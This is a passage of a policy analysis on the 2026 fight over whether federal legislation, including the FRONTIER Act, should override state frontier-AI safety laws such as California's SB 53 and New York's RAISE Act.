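Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft met opposition within hours, including from a House Democratic commission on AI. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake." His group had already started an advertising campaign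 in Trahan's home state. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that the draft took away state powers at once and left most safeguards for later.

More than 130 organizations, including unions, child-safety groups and a sponsor of SB 1047, signed Demand Progress' letter to congressional leaders, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

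Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with a much narrower override. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) covers outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risks. It expressly preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, laws that protect minors, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI. California's law on training data would apparently survive, since it does not concern catastrophic risk.

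There is good evidence that objections caused this change. The Institute for Law & AI said that Congress should not pass the June draft, but that a similar bill with a narrower override would be an excellent first step. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft because its override reached too far, then endorsed the July bill. *ICYMI* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) says that the narrower clause addressed the group's central concern. Trahan has an interest in appearing responsive, but the two texts support this account.

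Several AI safety groups also became more favorable to the bill, because of its stronger audits as well as its narrower override. In *What They're Saying* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. The unions were harder to satisfy. In a joint statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO and its allies said that any federal law "should be a floor, not a ceiling."

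### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

The rewrite was worse for opponents in one respect, because the new override has no end date. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized this and noted that the override would take effect immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. If the president signed the bill on March 1, California could no longer enforce its rules on safety frameworks from that day, but the new under secretary would have until late August to write the federal minimum requirements. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute proposed keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement is ready.

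The wording also leaves some important questions open:

- The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" but does not explain what "new" means. A judge could decide that SB 53 is old and may stay. The sponsors want the opposite, since the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the clause is aimed at.
- The section on incident reporting covers safety incidents "involving an AI model," not just a frontier model. It could therefore block a state from making the developer of a hospital's diagnostic software report dangerous errors. ARI warned of this kind of effect on patients.
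- The clause does not mention release bans, liability or a duty of reasonable care. On its face, a state could pass the toughest parts of SB 1047 again but could not require a safety report. Developers would argue that such a law conflicts with the federal system as a whole, and a court might agree.

On the three subjects it covers, the bill is mostly stricter than the laws it would replace. Developers would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which none of the three states requires. Each day of a violation would count separately, so a large developer that ignored its safety framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, while under SB 53 it might owe only $1 million. But states could not pass their own rules on these subjects if the federal rules proved too weak or federal officials stopped enforcing them, though state attorneys general could sue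 under the federal law.

The U.S. House of Representatives sent the bill to two committees on July 23 and has not voted on it. On September 16 Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in calling on House leaders to act immediately (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The draft that Senate negotiators were then discussing would also override state laws, Stan reported. In October Cantwell released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360.

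The proposals since then have favored a federal minimum. Trahan has proposed a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand. The SAFE AI Act outline of November 19 takes the same approach. Sara Jacobs, the California Democrat who leads it, called it "a floor – not a ceiling," and her Republican partner, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards, according to Jacobs's office.

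### The case for one national rule

Supporters of an override argue first that companies would otherwise have to follow many different state laws, with legal costs that small companies could least afford. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork."

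The three frontier laws are a poor example of a patchwork. Their thresholds, definitions and framework requirements are nearly identical, so a developer can publish one framework that satisfies all three. No state forbids what another requires, so the developer can follow the strictest rule on each point by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. After an incident it would have to notify four offices in three states, but it could send each much the same short statement. These costs are trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and smaller companies have few duties.

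The cost could grow, however. If every state copied New York and set up a $10 million office, and eight developers split the cost of each equally, each developer would pay $62.5 million a year. That would be 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 12.5% for one that earns $500 million. Other states may also choose different tests, as Michigan's pending bill does.

Differences in how states enforce their laws may matter sooner than differences in the laws' wording. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI had promised in its framework, only California could have sued. From 2027, New York's attorney general could interpret the same text differently, and the company might have to satisfy the stricter interpretation. This is a burden, though a clearly written framework would avoid most of it.

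Supporters also argue that state rules weaken American companies in competition with China. This concern is fair when applied to a release ban or an open-ended duty of care, which could keep a useful model off the market. It is much less convincing when applied to SB 53, which mostly requires what the leading companies already did. Those companies also have to follow the EU's more demanding rules, which Congress cannot override.

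Supporters of federal override also argue that a frontier model is the same product everywhere, so California's legislature in effect makes rules for people in Texas who never voted for it. California accepted similar reasoning within its own borders, since SB 53 overrides any new city or county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But if a lightly regulated developer in one state releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, people in every state are in danger. Interstate effects are therefore a good reason for Congress to write its own rule, but not for it to forbid state rules without replacing them.

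The best reason for a national rule is probably that judging whether a model could help build a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified information that state officials can't see. That supports federal testing and emergency powers, but it does not show that states should be barred from requiring incident reports.

### The case against an override

Opponents of a federal override expect Congress to take away state laws and then fail to protect people itself. Their fear is reasonable, since Congress has not passed a general privacy law after decades of debate. It is a decisive objection to a freeze on state laws, but a much weaker one to a bill that contains its own duties, as long as those duties begin when the state ones end.

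They also argue that states can correct mistakes faster. California had recommendations for a wider definition of safety incidents four months after the Hugging Face breach, although its legislature has not acted on them. States can also make bad rules quickly, but other states don't have to copy them, while a bad federal rule applies everywhere.

The letter published by Demand Progress criticized the June draft's distinction between developing a model and deploying it. If a state banned companies from offering a chatbot that explains how to make a bioweapon, the ban would seem to regulate deployment. But companies would comply mainly by training the model to refuse, so they could argue that the state was regulating development. The letter noted that critics of a California child-safety bill had already said it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

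This objection is strong for laws written specifically about AI. The letter overextended it to racial discrimination in lending, because the June draft preserved general civil rights laws. The July bill avoids most of the problem by listing subjects instead of relying on the line between development and deployment, though its wording on incidents reintroduces some of it.

The letter's last argument is that the cost of lawsuits might deter states from suing. An attorney general might not want to spend years in court against some of the world's richest companies, even if the state would eventually win. Nobody can count the cases that states would never bring, but the argument gets stronger as the override gets vaguer, so an undefined word such as "new" matters a good deal.

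### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

In what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism," states would pass matching laws first, and Congress would then write them into federal law. The states' agreement would substitute for the deal that Congress has not managed to reach. This differs from the way Americans often describe states, as laboratories that try out different laws, after which Congress may adopt the one that works best.

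The idea fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois law. It also gives the company a reason to want Congress to act soon, while the state laws are still mild.

Whether this would protect the public depends on whether states can keep legislating after Congress copies them. If the federal law set a minimum, states could keep experimenting and Congress could copy them again, but if it replaced state laws, the process would stop after one round. For example, if Congress had replaced SB 53 with an identical federal law in late 2025, Illinois could not have added the audit that the FRONTIER Act later took up and extended.

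### Did the threat change what states passed?

The threat of an override did not stop Democratic states from acting. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order, and the Illinois legislature passed a stronger law five months later. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reported that states were increasingly doing what the president had warned them not to do.

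The prospect of federal override may have changed what state legislators wrote. Matching laws are the best answer to the complaint about a patchwork, and the letter to congressional leaders said that states had "intentionally harmonized" theirs. New York's final law closely matches California's, but the companies also wanted the laws to match, so it is impossible to tell how much concern about federal override influenced Hochul. Illinois legislators added an audit requirement that made their law different, which is evidence against a large effect.

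Republican states were more exposed to pressure from a Republican White House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, introduced a bill in 2026 that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The White House told the state's Senate leaders in February that it opposed the bill, and the bill did not pass. This is the clearest case of federal pressure apparently stopping a frontier bill, although many state bills fail without federal opposition.

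Colorado is a more doubtful example. Trump's order had criticized its law against discrimination by AI systems, and in May 2026 the state replaced that law with a weaker one. But the governor had been asking for changes since he signed the original in 2024, so the state might well have weakened it anyway.

The threat of an override also unintentionally gave legislators bargaining power, because companies wanted an override so much. Each time opponents in Congress blocked one, they were offered more in the next proposal. The 2025 moratorium offered states nothing. A year later, the June draft offered federal duties and audits, and the July bill offered stricter duties and a narrower override.

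### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, so a freeze on state laws now has almost no chance of passing. Cantwell, who helped remove the moratorium, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act and every other pending bill will expire with the current Congress, and sponsors will have to introduce them again.

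A federal replacement for state laws is still possible, because Democrats are divided on it. Democrats Trahan, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws, and Amy Klobuchar helped negotiate the Senate draft. Many Democrats would prefer a federal minimum, but Trump has spent a year trying to weaken state laws. He would have to sign the bill, or two thirds of both houses would have to pass it over his veto.

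The argument was still going on in December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described competing views from a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate. The outgoing Congress could try to attach an override to a bill it has to pass, as its leaders tried to do a year earlier. Unless it succeeds, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1, 2027. The longer they and SB 53 operate without conflict, the harder it will be to argue that companies need protection from a patchwork of state laws.
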